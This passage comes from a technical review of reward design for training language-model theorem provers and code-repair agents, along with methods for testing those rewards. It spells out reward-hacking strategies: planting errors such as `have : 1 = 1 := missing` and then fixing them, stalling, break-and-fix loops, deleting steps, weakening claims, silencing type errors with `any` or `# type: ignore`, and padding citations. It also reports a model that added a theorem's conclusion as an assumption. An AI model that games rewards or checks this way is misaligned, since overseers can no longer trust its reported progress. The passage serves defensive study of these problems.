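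A small edit can be enough to repair a proof, though. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026), a fixed rule that added one identifier repaired 109 of 139 eligible proofs that had failed after changes to the program's structure. The median repair changed two tokens. A reward that favoured large edits would undervalue such repairs.

### How much the messages help

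When a model repairs a proof after reading its error messages, the extra attempt alone may explain the success. Wang and colleagues compared training with and without explanations, but both versions saw Lean's messages. Leaving out the explanations raised Goedel's repair rate from 34.6 to 36.7 per cent and Qwen's from 27.4 to 31.2 per cent. Deng and colleagues compared repair with no repair, so some of their gain may come from the second, larger model that repair added.

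Woodcock and colleagues tested the first message separately. They ran the model on each of the 12 failed proofs three times with the message and three times without it, with one attempt per run. The model produced a valid repair in 24 of the 36 runs with the message and 22 of the 36 without it. It did better with the message in four pairs of runs and worse in two, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

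A larger experiment on type errors found a clearer effect. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, planted 60 type errors in programs written in Shplait, a small teaching language. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model to repair each one ten times at four levels of detail:

| Feedback | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Test failures only | 33.5 |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7 |
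| Types and the place where they conflict | 47.8 |
| Types and every expression involved | 52.8 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the same four rates ranged only from 92.8 to 95.7 per cent. Detailed messages may therefore matter less once a model can find the mistake without them.

### Suppressing type errors

Type checkers give programmers explicit ways to silence an error. TypeScript skips nearly all checks on a value of type `any`, and Python's `Any` type is similar. A comment such as `# type: ignore` makes a Python type checker ignore the errors on that line. Unlike `sorry` in Lean, these normally produce no warning.

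In Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment, nearly all repairs that removed the type error were genuine. Of the 872 programs that passed the type checker, 854 (97.9 per cent) also passed every test. But the model saw test failures as well as type errors and could keep trying, so this rate does not apply to a model rewarded for type checking alone. Each program also had only one planted mistake. In an earlier version of the study, some planted errors were in code that the tests never ran, and meaningless edits passed as successful repairs.

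Data on how often catch-all types are used come mostly from studies of finished code. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 sets of type-related TypeScript changes by coding agents with 269 by people. The agents added the catch-all type `any` an average of 2.16 times per set of changes, and the people 0.24 times. The agents also used more assertions that bypass type checks. These figures do not show how many of the additions silenced an error, and the agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks from the people.

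The number of remaining errors can be the same whether a repair fixes an error or only silences it. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) compares SALT and AIDER, two tools that add types to Python programs. The type checker raised similar numbers of alarms on their output, but AIDER used `Any` alone as a type 82.3 per cent more often.

Suppression is sometimes the right repair, because a type checker or code analyser can report a problem that does not exist. The tool in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a value flagged as possibly missing is always present. If so, it adds a cast that silences the error without changing how the program runs. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) likewise classifies each warning as true or false before fixing or suppressing it. Apart from timeouts, Lean has no real equivalent of a false alarm, since an error means the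 submitted text is not a complete proof.

A repair can also fix a real error without advancing the task. The developers of Pyrefly, a Python type checker, found that its errors distracted coding agents in projects with few type annotations. The agents corrected imports and type signatures in nearby code instead of completing their task. In well-annotated projects, type checking raised the agents' success rate from about 80 to 84 per cent.

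### False successes in proof repair

Apparently no published study separates a prover's unsuccessful repairs into those that advance the proof and those that only silence an error. Woodcock and colleagues come closest, classifying each run by whether Isabelle accepted the final repair and whether the repair stayed within the part of the file they had allowed the model to change. This classification does not show whether a rejected repair brought the proof closer to completion.

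Of 144 accepted repairs, 6 (4.2 per cent) went outside the permitted part. One added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption, and the other five deleted surrounding text that the model had been told to preserve. All six came from the two set-ups in which the model could edit the whole file and try again after an error, where they made up 8.7 per cent of the 69 accepted repairs. The model had not been trained on this task, so these rates do not show how a model trained with a reward for acceptance would behave.

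In another set-up, the model could return only the proof. This produced 29 valid repairs and no false successes in 36 runs, compared with 31 valid repairs and 3 false successes in the matching set-up with access to the whole file. The restriction stops the model from changing the theorem or the text around it, but the model can still replace a useful claim inside the proof with a trivial one.

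## Assigning credit across several turns of repair

A prover that reads Lean's messages and tries again produces a series of scripts, and the training method must assign a reward to each one. Each script and Lean's response to it form a turn. All the turns on one theorem form an episode, which ends when Lean accepts a proof or the prover runs out of turns.

In what follows, $E_t$ is the error count at turn $t$, and a count of zero stands for an accepted proof.

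### Four rewards for the same episode

Training code can reward an episode in at least four ways:

- Final success: 1 if the episode ends with an accepted proof, and 0 otherwise.
- A score at every turn: here the count score, $1 - \min(E_t,5)/5$, summed over all turns.
- Discounted success: $\gamma^{t-1}$ for a proof accepted at turn $t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1.
- Improvement: the drop in the error count from each turn to the next, summed over the episode.

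The table applies them to five episodes of at most four turns, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The last column shows a version of the improvement reward that ignores any rise in the count.

| Errors at each turn | Final success | Score at every turn | Discounted success | Improvement | Improvement, rises ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 6 |
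| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 1, 6, 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

When every turn is scored, a prover gets the highest total by leaving one error in place until its turns run out, because success ends the episode and forfeits the later scores. One fix is to award 1 for each unused turn after a success. A proof accepted at once then earns 4, an honest repair 3.8 and the stalled episode 3.2. However, the episode that begins with six errors and succeeds at the second turn earns only 3, still less than the stalled one.

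Final success has no such flaw, but it gives the prover little reason to improve a first attempt that it can easily repair. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_1$ and a single repair succeeds with probability $p_2$. The expected discounted reward is

$$p_1 + \gamma(1-p_1)p_2$$

Raising $p_1$ by one percentage point raises the expected return by $1-\gamma p_2$ points. Without a discount and with $p_2 = 0.9$, the gain is a tenth of a point. The gain is never negative, so failing on purpose doesn't help unless the failed attempt makes the next one more likely to succeed.

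A prover can sometimes do better by using its first turn to submit an outline and see what goals Lean reports. If $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chances of success on the first attempt and the repair, are both 0.3, an honest attempt followed by a repair succeeds 51 per cent of the time. If the outline raises the second attempt's chance to 60 per cent, it is the better choice, and it is hardly cheating. Multiplying the reward for second-turn success by 0.5 would reverse the preference, since the expected reward would be 0.405 for the honest attempt and 0.3 for the outline.

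Even a mild discount has a strong effect when every episode in a group succeeds. Under GRPO, rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give the proof accepted on the first attempt an advantage of 1.73.

### Planted errors and loops

The improvement reward looks like the most direct way to encourage repair, but nearly all its terms cancel:

$$(E_1 - E_2) + (E_2 - E_3) + \dots + (E_{T-1} - E_T) = E_1 - E_T$$

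Only the first and last error counts matter, and the prover controls both. It can add six lines such as `have : 1 = 1 := missing`, each of which makes Lean report an unknown name, and delete them at the next turn to earn 6. A prover that corrects one genuine mistake earns 1, and one that gets the proof right immediately earns nothing.

Adding a reward for success does not remove the incentive to plant errors and then fix them. Suppose success earns 1 and each removed error earns 0.1. In a group with three proofs accepted at the first turn and one accepted after the prover plants and removes six errors, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.6. The planted errors then get an advantage of 1.73. Training can create this habit even if the prover never discovers planting as a strategy, because some first attempts are messier than others by chance, and training would reinforce the messy ones that the prover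 later cleaned up.

If increases in the error count aren't penalized, the prover can also break and fix the same lines repeatedly. Each cycle in the table's last row earns 5, so the total grows without limit as the number of turns increases. The prover has to leave at least one error each time, because an accepted proof would end the episode. Penalizing increases stops the prover from gaining more reward with each cycle, but it can still gain reward by planting errors.

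RLAssist, the early network for correcting C programs, could do neither, because it did not choose its starting programs and the environment rejected any edit that added errors.

The first protection can also work for provers. If every repair in a GRPO group starts from the same failed script, $E_1$ is the same for each and cancels when training subtracts the group's mean reward. Planting errors then gains nothing, as long as the repair reward does not also reinforce the first attempt.

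### Potential-based shaping

A more general remedy is potential-based shaping, the theory that Kim and Yun borrowed to motivate their tactic scores. It assigns each state $s$ of an episode a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which should be higher in more promising states. Each turn then earns the change in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping rewards over an episode add up to the final potential minus the starting one. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged only if the prover can't influence either of these potentials.

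Suppose the potential is minus the error count. The choice of start and end makes a large difference:

| Where the potential starts and ends | Total for the episode | Errors 1, 0 | Errors 6, 0 | Errors 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attempt, at the last script | $E_1 - E_T$ | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Before the first attempt, at the last script | $-E_T$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Before the first attempt, then reset to 0 at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

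The first row repeats the improvement reward. The second starts from the theorem without a proof, whose potential is fixed at 0. Planting six errors now lowers the first turn's reward by 6, and removing them only makes up that loss.

But the second row's total still depends on the final error count. As with any reward based on that count, an unsuccessful prover can increase the total by deleting its failed claims or wrapping its tactics in `try`. Resetting the potential to 0 at the end also removes this incentive.

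This last version is safe, but it adds the same total reward to every episode. It therefore has no effect when training gives a whole episode a single advantage, as GRPO does, and a group in which every episode fails stays tied. Shaping can help a method that credits turns separately and does not simply add up all later rewards, but a misleading potential can still slow learning, for example by penalising a correct repair that exposes hidden errors.

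### A proposal for compiler and language-server feedback

Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, applied this formula to agents that edit ordinary code. A language server is the program that supplies a code editor with error messages, definitions and safe renaming. After each action, Zhang's system records the number $D$ of reported problems, a score $S$ for whether an edit is safe to apply, and a score $A$ for how confidently the system has located the code to edit. The last two range from 0 to 1. The potential is

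$$\Phi = -w_D D + w_S S + w_A A$$

and a failed tool call carries a separate penalty. In one of the paper's examples, an agent previews the renaming of a function. The number of problems falls from 5 to 2, the safety score rises from 0 to 1, and the confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

A coding project exists before the agent's first edit, so the potential can start at the right value, and the agent loses as much reward for planting an error as it gains for removing it. The discount still matters, though. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten unfixed problems give a potential of $-5$, each turn that changes nothing earns $0.9 \times (-5) + 5 = 0.5$. Discounting later rewards at the same rate offsets this, but training code that added up the rewards without discounting would reward the agent for leaving the problems alone.

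The other detail is that the reward ignores the change in $D$ when the agent switches the scope of its check between a whole project and a single file. Taken literally, this rule would let an agent add three errors to a file without penalty while switching from the project to that file, and then earn 1.5 for removing them. It could repeat the cycle by adding three more errors while switching back. Zhang allows an evaluator to fix one scope for the comparison, which closes the loophole.

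The paper, as revised in May 2026, contains worked examples and two formal results but no training experiment, so it doesn't show how an agent trained on this reward behaves. The first result is that the same frozen project always gives the same record. The second is that, with $\gamma = 1$, a turn never earns a negative reward if no component gets worse and no tool call fails. Zhang presents the reward as a supplement to a measure of task success and acknowledges that the penalty for failed tool calls can change which strategy is best.

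### Revisions that change nothing

Outside formal proof, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Google's Gemini models could solve a problem and then revise the answer. The models received no feedback on the first answer, only a prompt that it might contain an error. Before training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 52.6 per cent to 41.4.

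Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both answers but did not increase the difference between them. The model learned to give a good first answer and then leave it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues explain that this strategy receives as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, while a KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This teaches the model to change its answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

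$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)r_1 + (1+\alpha)r_2$$

Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, which gives the first answer a negative weight. With $\alpha = 2$, two correct answers earn 2, but a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 3. The shaping potential starts after the first attempt, so a wrong first answer raises the total.

The results show no sign that the model took advantage of this:

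| Training | First answer correct (%) | Second answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on one answer only | 61.8 | 59.4 |

First-answer accuracy was the same with and without the bonus, possibly because the bonus gave the model no incentive to change its first answer. If training credits the bonus only to the text of the second answer, $r_1$ is already fixed and acts as a baseline. The KL penalty could also have limited changes to the first answer. On a separate coding benchmark, SCoRe lowered first-attempt accuracy from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, or by about two problems, and raised second-attempt accuracy from 56.7 to 64.6 per cent.

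SCoRe's revisions also helped when the number of answers was held fixed. A majority vote over 32 answers per problem raised accuracy by 10.5 points when half of the answers were revisions, compared with 7.4 points when all of them were fresh.

A prover gains less by leaving its answer unchanged in Lean, because Lean reports that the attempt failed and the same script will normally fail again. An accepted proof ends the episode, so the prover cannot spoil it with a bad revision. *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, a later paper, obtained useful repairs without SCoRe's bonus or its first stage.

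### Leanabell-Prover-V2

The Leanabell team started from two 7-billion-parameter provers, one from the Kimina series and one from DeepSeek. In each training episode, the model reasons, writes a proof and sends it to Lean. If the proof fails, Lean's messages are added to the text and the model continues with one revised proof. The main reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof, and correct formatting earns a smaller reward, for example 0.2 compared with 1.

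The episode's text includes messages that Lean wrote, not the model. Without a correction, rewarding a successful episode would also make those messages more probable, so the prover would learn to write error messages of its own. The team therefore masks these tokens in training, so the prover can still read them but doesn't learn to produce them.

Episodes with a repair also vary greatly in length. GRPO averages the training loss within each episode first, which gives each token in a long episode less weight. Training collapsed when the team tried this, so they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that weights all tokens equally.

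The table gives miniF2F scores with 32 first attempts per theorem:

| Model | From Kimina (%) | From DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without feedback | 65.5 | 75.6 |
| With feedback, first attempts only | 64.7 | 75.4 |
| With feedback and one repair | 68.4 | 76.6 |
| With feedback and up to three repairs | 69.2 | 76.6 |

The repairs come on top of the 32 first attempts, so the fourth row allows up to 64 scripts per theorem. With 128 fresh attempts, the Kimina starting model reached 67.2 per cent and the DeepSeek one 76.2. The trained models did slightly better with at most half as many scripts, but this comparison combines the effects of training and repair. To test repair alone, the team would also need to give the trained models 64 fresh attempts, and it does not report that result.

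The third row comes closest to testing for deliberately bad first attempts. After training with feedback, the Kimina model scored 0.8 points lower on first attempts than it did after training without feedback, and the DeepSeek model scored 0.2 points lower. The larger difference is two theorems out of 244, so it isn't evidence that the provers had begun to plant errors. Planting errors would also have gained them little, since the reward did not depend on improvement.

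The models could have learned by imitation to write a failed proof before a correct one. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained each model on about 7,000 examples. In about 2,000 of these, the model learned to write both a failed proof and its correction. In about 2,000 others, the failed proof was part of the prompt, so the model learned to write only the correction.

The team also tried adding bonuses for the number of tactics, for powerful tactics and for tactics that close goals. These scored 69.2, 68.0 and 67.2 per cent respectively, against 68.4 for the simple reward, a difference of at most three theorems. The bonuses applied only to accepted proofs, so they could not have given different rewards to different failed attempts.

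### Other provers that learned to repair

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats writing a proof and repairing one as separate tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model must write a whole proof for half the inputs and make the first repair of a failed proof for the other half. A successful repair does not add to the reward of the failed attempt, which removes the incentive to plant errors.

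At test time, the prover can make two repairs after each first attempt. On miniF2F with 32 attempts, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 88.1 to 90.4 per cent, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 84.6 to 86.7. On PutnamBench, the larger model's total rose from 43 problems to 57. An attempt with repairs may contain three scripts instead of one, but its token limit is only a third higher, at 40,000 instead of 30,000, so the budgets with and without repairs are closer when measured in tokens than in scripts.

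In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, Gupta, Limperg and Ghai compared repair with fresh attempts at a fixed number of scripts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, using outlines for it to fill in and about 27,000 examples of error correction. The model proved 58.6 per cent of miniF2F in one run of up to eight turns, more than their earlier checkpoints proved with 32 fresh attempts. Four such runs, which also use at most 32 scripts, proved 68.9 per cent.

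The checkpoint trained only on finished proofs did better with eight fresh attempts than with eight turns of repair. The final model proved 50.4 per cent of problems when given all its earlier attempts and 58.6 per cent when given only the latest one and Lean's reply.

Gupta and colleagues warn that examples of error correction might teach a model to begin with a wrong proof. Their model succeeded less often on the first turn after training on outlines, because about two thirds of those examples start with a proof full of `sorry` placeholders. The model was imitating unfinished first attempts and received no reward for improvement.

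Gupta and colleagues say that Kimina-Prover also has a form of whole-proof repair. The smaller Kimina models in the other experiments could not use Lean's messages until the researchers trained them to, so their scores are baselines for repair rather than evidence about it.

Many recent tool-using provers do not train on repair. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* describes one of them, Numina-Lean-Agent, as the coding agent Claude Code with an extended set of Lean tools. Tan distinguishes feedback that changes the model during training from feedback that the model only reads while it works, and systems like Numina-Lean-Agent use the second kind. Their scores therefore show how useful Lean's messages are to a strong general model, but not how a reward for repair would change that model.

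Tool-using provers trained with reinforcement learning, such as those in *Seed-Prover 1.5* and *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, have mostly been rewarded only for the final result. Under such a reward, a prover that deliberately introduces an error in order to fix it gains nothing and uses up a tool call. But when successful repairs are rare, as in Tan's Dafny training, most episodes fail and receive the same reward.

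### Training only on repairs that led to a proof

In *Compile to Compress*, Li and colleagues do not score individual repairs. For each training problem, their prover keeps repairing its latest failed script until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out. Only the successful chains become examples for supervised training. The team then repeats the process with the improved model.

Each example shows the model one failed script, with Lean's messages inserted at the lines they refer to, and asks for an analysis and a corrected script. The failed first attempt is part of the prompt, so the model does not learn to write it. Removing errors earns no credit unless the chain of repairs ends in a proof. A shallow repair can still enter the training data, but only if a later repair in the same chain completes the proof.

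The failures also come from the prover itself, unlike those in APRIL, Wang and colleagues' dataset of artificially broken proofs. Li and colleagues inspected 200 examples from each of four training sets and found that between 186 and 198 in each set kept a substantial part of the failed proof.

At test time, each fresh proof or repair counts as one attempt. The simplest search chooses at random between starting again and repairing any earlier failure. On average, about five of 64 attempts are fresh starts and the rest are repairs. Li and colleagues also trained each prover on whole proofs alone, using about twice as many examples, to check whether extra training explained the gain.

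| Training and search | miniF2F, 64 attempts (%) | PutnamBench, 64 attempts | PutnamBench, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina 8B, fresh attempts | 77.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Kimina 8B, trained on whole proofs, fresh attempts | 75.4 | 12 | 16 |
| Kimina 8B, trained on repairs, random search | 81.2 | 17 | 21 |
| Goedel 32B, fresh attempts | 84.4 | 32 | 41 |
| Goedel 32B, trained on whole proofs, fresh attempts | 84.8 | 28 | 44 |
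| Goedel 32B, trained on repairs, random search | 84.4 | 63 | 104 |

This is the clearest advantage for repair at an equal number of attempts. The advantage is large on PutnamBench but absent on miniF2F for the stronger prover. A second model, trained to choose which script to work on, raised the PutnamBench totals at 256 attempts to 25 and 110.

According to Li and colleagues, replacing fresh attempts with repairs helps only when a repair's probability of success, $p_r$, is higher than a fresh attempt's, $p_d$. This condition often doesn't hold for easy theorems. Among miniF2F problems that the original Goedel model had needed between 5 and 64 attempts to solve, fresh attempts solved 77 per cent and a single chain of repairs solved 62 per cent. Repair did better on the 55 problems that the original Kimina model had not solved in 64 attempts, where a chain of repairs solved 11 and fresh attempts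 solved 6.

The Goedel baseline is weaker than its developers' own results. Lin and colleagues report that it solved 43 PutnamBench problems with 32 fresh attempts, while Li and colleagues measured 32 problems solved with 64 attempts and 41 with 256. The two teams used different versions of Lean and may have set different output limits. Some of the repair-trained model's advantage over fresh attempts could come from this weaker baseline. However, the repair-trained model also compares well with the repair results that Lin and colleagues report. It solved 110 problems with 256 scripts, while they report 86 solved with 184 attempts and up to two repairs each, or up to 552 scripts.

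Only part of the improvement came from the new training. Random search with the original Goedel model, which already had some training in repair, solved 46 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts. A first round of supervised training raised this to 47. Training on the prover's own successful chains then raised it to 63, but lowered the ProofNet score from 26.4 to 23.7 per cent.

A repair attempt has a longer prompt than a fresh attempt but usually a shorter answer, so the same number of attempts can differ in cost. On PutnamBench, the repair-trained Goedel model read 510 million tokens and wrote 476 million, while the original model, making fresh attempts, read 54 million and wrote 925 million. Writing a token normally costs much more than reading one, so repair was probably cheaper as well.

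Under this method, a theorem still adds nothing to the training data if every chain fails, however close the last script came to a proof.

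## Testing a graded reward before and during training

A graded reward is a program, so a developer can test it on edited proofs before training any prover. An edit test checks whether the score rises after an edit that doesn't improve the proof, and a continuation test checks whether proofs with higher scores are closer to completion.

### The edit test

The developer collects a few hundred failed proofs from the prover, one per theorem, and makes one edit to a copy of each. The edits delete a failing step, comment it out, replace it with a stub, wrap it in `try`, flatten the layout or weaken an intermediate claim, so none of them adds any mathematics. Lean then checks both versions, and the developer records whether the score rises, stays the same or falls.

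Deleting a surplus tactic can complete a proof, so the test should leave out any pair in which Lean accepts the edited version. Weakening a false claim can also be an improvement, so the test should weaken only true claims that later steps need.

The table uses invented numbers for 200 failed proofs. The score is the count score from earlier sections, with each `sorry` counted as an error.

| Edit (invented numbers) | Eligible proofs | Score rises | Unchanged | Score falls |
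|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or comment out a failing step | 180 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Replace it with `sorry` | 180 | 10 | 140 | 30 |
| Wrap it in `try` | 180 | 15 | 145 | 20 |
| Remove the bullets | 120 | 95 | 25 | 0 |
| Replace a failing claim with a trivial one | 150 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Prove a failing claim correctly | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The last row is a control. Without it, a score that never changed would pass the test. The score rises for 63 per cent of genuine repairs but for 79 per cent of proofs changed only by removing their bullets, so a prover could learn to remove bullets before it learned to repair proofs.

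How often the score rises matters more than by how much, because GRPO can magnify even a tiny rise when every attempt in a group fails.

The closest published precedent concerns search agents, language models that look up documents and cite them in their answers. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) edited logged runs of these agents and compared the reward before and after each edit. One edit deleted all the searches but kept the answer and citations. Another replaced a citation with one to a real document the agent had never retrieved.

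They counted a tie as a success for the edit, which makes sense when the edited run is clearly worse. Failed proofs need a separate column for ties, because a binary reward gives both versions 0.

If the score never rises, the developer should still report an upper limit on the true rate. For $n$ independent theorems, the one-sided 95 per cent limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Liu and colleagues found no successful deletion among 593 questions, which gives a limit of 0.5 per cent. With 180 theorems, the limit would be 1.7 per cent.

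### The continuation test

The continuation test compares two failed attempts at the same theorem by generating fresh continuations from each, the method used earlier to measure progress in repairs. If the score measures progress, the attempt with the higher score should lead to complete proofs more often.

One useful summary is the share of pairs that the score ranks in the wrong order, counting each tie as half. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) call this the selection error in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. A binary reward also has a selection error of 0.5 on pairs of failed proofs, because every pair ties.

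Both attempts need to be at the same theorem because GRPO only compares attempts at the same theorem. Attempts at easy theorems tend to have fewer errors and more successful continuations, so the score could correlate well with success overall even if it couldn't distinguish the better of two attempts at one theorem.

When the sets of continuations are small, chance differences between them push the measured selection error towards 0.5. The test also gives no information about theorems that the prover never finishes from either starting point, which are often the ones a graded reward influences most.

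### Why a good average is not enough

If 1 per cent of a prover's failed attempts are nearly empty, only about 2 per cent of random pairs include one. Even if the score ranks these attempts above every other failure, the selection error rises by at most two percentage points.

Training, however, reinforces the highest scores in each group rather than sampling pairs at random. A group of 32 failures has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one nearly empty attempt, which then receives the largest advantage. If these attempts grow to 5 per cent of the total, the chance rises to 81 per cent.

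Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between the average and the extremes. Replacing a citation with an unretrieved document lowered the original reward by 0.49 on average, even when they chose the highest-scoring of eight replacements. But for 6.7 per cent of questions, that replacement scored at least as high as the honest version. When they chose candidates another way, the share rose from 4.4 per cent with one candidate to 13.7 per cent with the best of 16.

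More penalties did not always help. Strengthening only the penalty for citing unretrieved documents left no successful edits. A larger set of penalties lowered the average reward for edited runs further, yet 3.4 per cent of the edits still succeeded. In these cases, the new citation triggered one penalty but removed another that the original had incurred. A Lean reward that penalised both errors and length could have the same problem, since deleting a failed step can reduce both penalties.

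### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing tests a program with many generated inputs, including deliberately awkward ones. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to programs that check mathematical answers, structured tool calls and Python code. For each task, Ray wrote a checker with deliberate bugs and a stricter one for comparison, then ran both on the same generated answers.

Over ten random seeds, the buggy checkers accepted 83 per cent of wrong mathematical answers, 87 per cent of wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none. These rates do not show how common such bugs are, because Ray designed both the bugs and the inputs that triggered them.

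The first version of the mathematical checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it looked for the first number anywhere in the text. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and stricter number matching then reduced it to zero. A developer can add rules to a Lean reward one at a time and test each in the same way.

Ray also tested existing tools, including the schema validator jsonschema, which accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. An edit test in Lean therefore has to record timeouts and other incomplete runs separately, or they could be mistaken for successful rejections.

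A simple search then looked for answer templates with high rewards. With the buggy mathematical checker, the mean reward reached 0.97, while only 15 per cent of the answers were correct according to the strict checker. In a separate test, two queries were enough to find a wrong answer that earned a reward in 94 of 100 trials. The search chose from a fixed set of templates and trained no language model, so it does not show how quickly a prover would find a similar flaw.

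### FormalRewardBench

Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, in *FormalRewardBench* (2026), tested how well language models can judge Lean proofs. Their benchmark contains 250 pairs, each with a correct proof and a flawed one, based on miniF2F problems. It has 50 pairs for each of five kinds of flaw:

- **Minimal change:** Claude Opus 4.5 makes one small edit to a correct proof, such as using the wrong assumption.
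- **Misleading comments:** it adds confident explanations to a proof that a prover got wrong.
- **Python:** it writes a Python program instead of a Lean proof.
- **Forced mistake:** it writes a proof with a typical error, such as a misapplied lemma.
- **Long proof:** it writes an elaborate proof that fails.

Except for the Python answers, every flawed proof had to parse but fail Lean's check. A filter removed trivial errors, and the researchers inspected 50 of the pairs themselves.

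In one setting, a model scored each proof separately. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, giving the correct proof a higher score in 70.1 per cent of pairs. In the other, a model compared the two proofs directly and had to choose correctly in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time. The table gives results for this setting:

| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) | Selene-1-70B (%) | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B (%) |
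|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 46 | 44 | 8 |
| Misleading comments | 52 | 44 | 28 |
| Python | 72 | 96 | 46 |
| Forced mistake | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| Long proof | 60 | 20 | 22 |
| Reported total | 59.8 | 44.4 | 24.4 |

The five scores for Claude Opus 4.5 average 56 per cent, not the reported 59.8. Selene, a model trained to judge answers, nearly always rejected Python but did worse than chance on forced mistakes and long proofs. The Goedel prover scored at about chance overall, so skill at writing proofs did not carry over to judging them. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote the flawed material, which may have raised or lowered its score.

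These results are evidence against replacing Lean's messages with a language model's opinion. They are less informative about an error count, because Lean would separate every pair correctly. A graded reward has to rank two failed proofs, and the benchmark contains no such pairs. The benchmark's minimal-change proofs would still be good material for the edit test, since each has a known correct version to use as the control.

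### Logging the true reward during training

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model on a flawed reward and measured the results against an exact one. The model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The exact reward is high when an explanation cites those features and no others.

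A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps on each of several flawed rewards, while the exact program also scored every answer. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from different seeds.

| Training reward | Selection error | Final true reward | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
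| Cited features are sufficient | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Decision is correct | 0.45 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Exact, with 15% noise per feature | 0.19 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Language model as judge | 0.09 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

A model can exploit the sufficiency reward by citing every feature, which is always sufficient. In the first run, the model's reward on held-out cases reached 0.940 while its true reward fell to 0.667. Counting the cited features revealed the padding, but a length check would have missed it because the answers became slightly shorter.

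The noisy reward did about as much damage without causing padding. The reward for a correct decision failed differently, because nearly every answer contained the right decision and 137 of 150 steps therefore had no differences in reward to learn from.

In ten further comparisons with a new implementation, the sufficiency reward always did worse than the exact one, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn to pad, but they can't be used to predict how much worse a prover would do.

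A developer training a prover can easily log the true pass rate alongside the graded reward. That pass rate needs an axiom check, because *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* found accepted proofs that contained hidden placeholders. Lean doesn't measure how much true progress a failed proof has made, so the developer has to use the continuation test for that.

### What to watch during training

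Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that it is impossible, in general, to tell from training records alone which accepted answers are wrong, because two situations with the same rewards but different correct answers would produce identical records. In their experiment, a small model had to replace a row of digits, but the checker tested only the last two. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers and used the results to correct training, 95.2 per cent of answers were correct.

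The same limit applies to a graded reward on theorems the prover never proves. Simple measurements can show where to look, but someone still has to inspect failed proofs or run continuations from them.

| Measurement | Pattern | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error count and pass rate | Errors fall, pass rate does not rise | The prover is improving its score without getting closer to proofs |
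| Length of failed proofs | Fewer tactics and claims | Deletion or flattening |
| Length of failed proofs | More tactics, same open goals | Padding |
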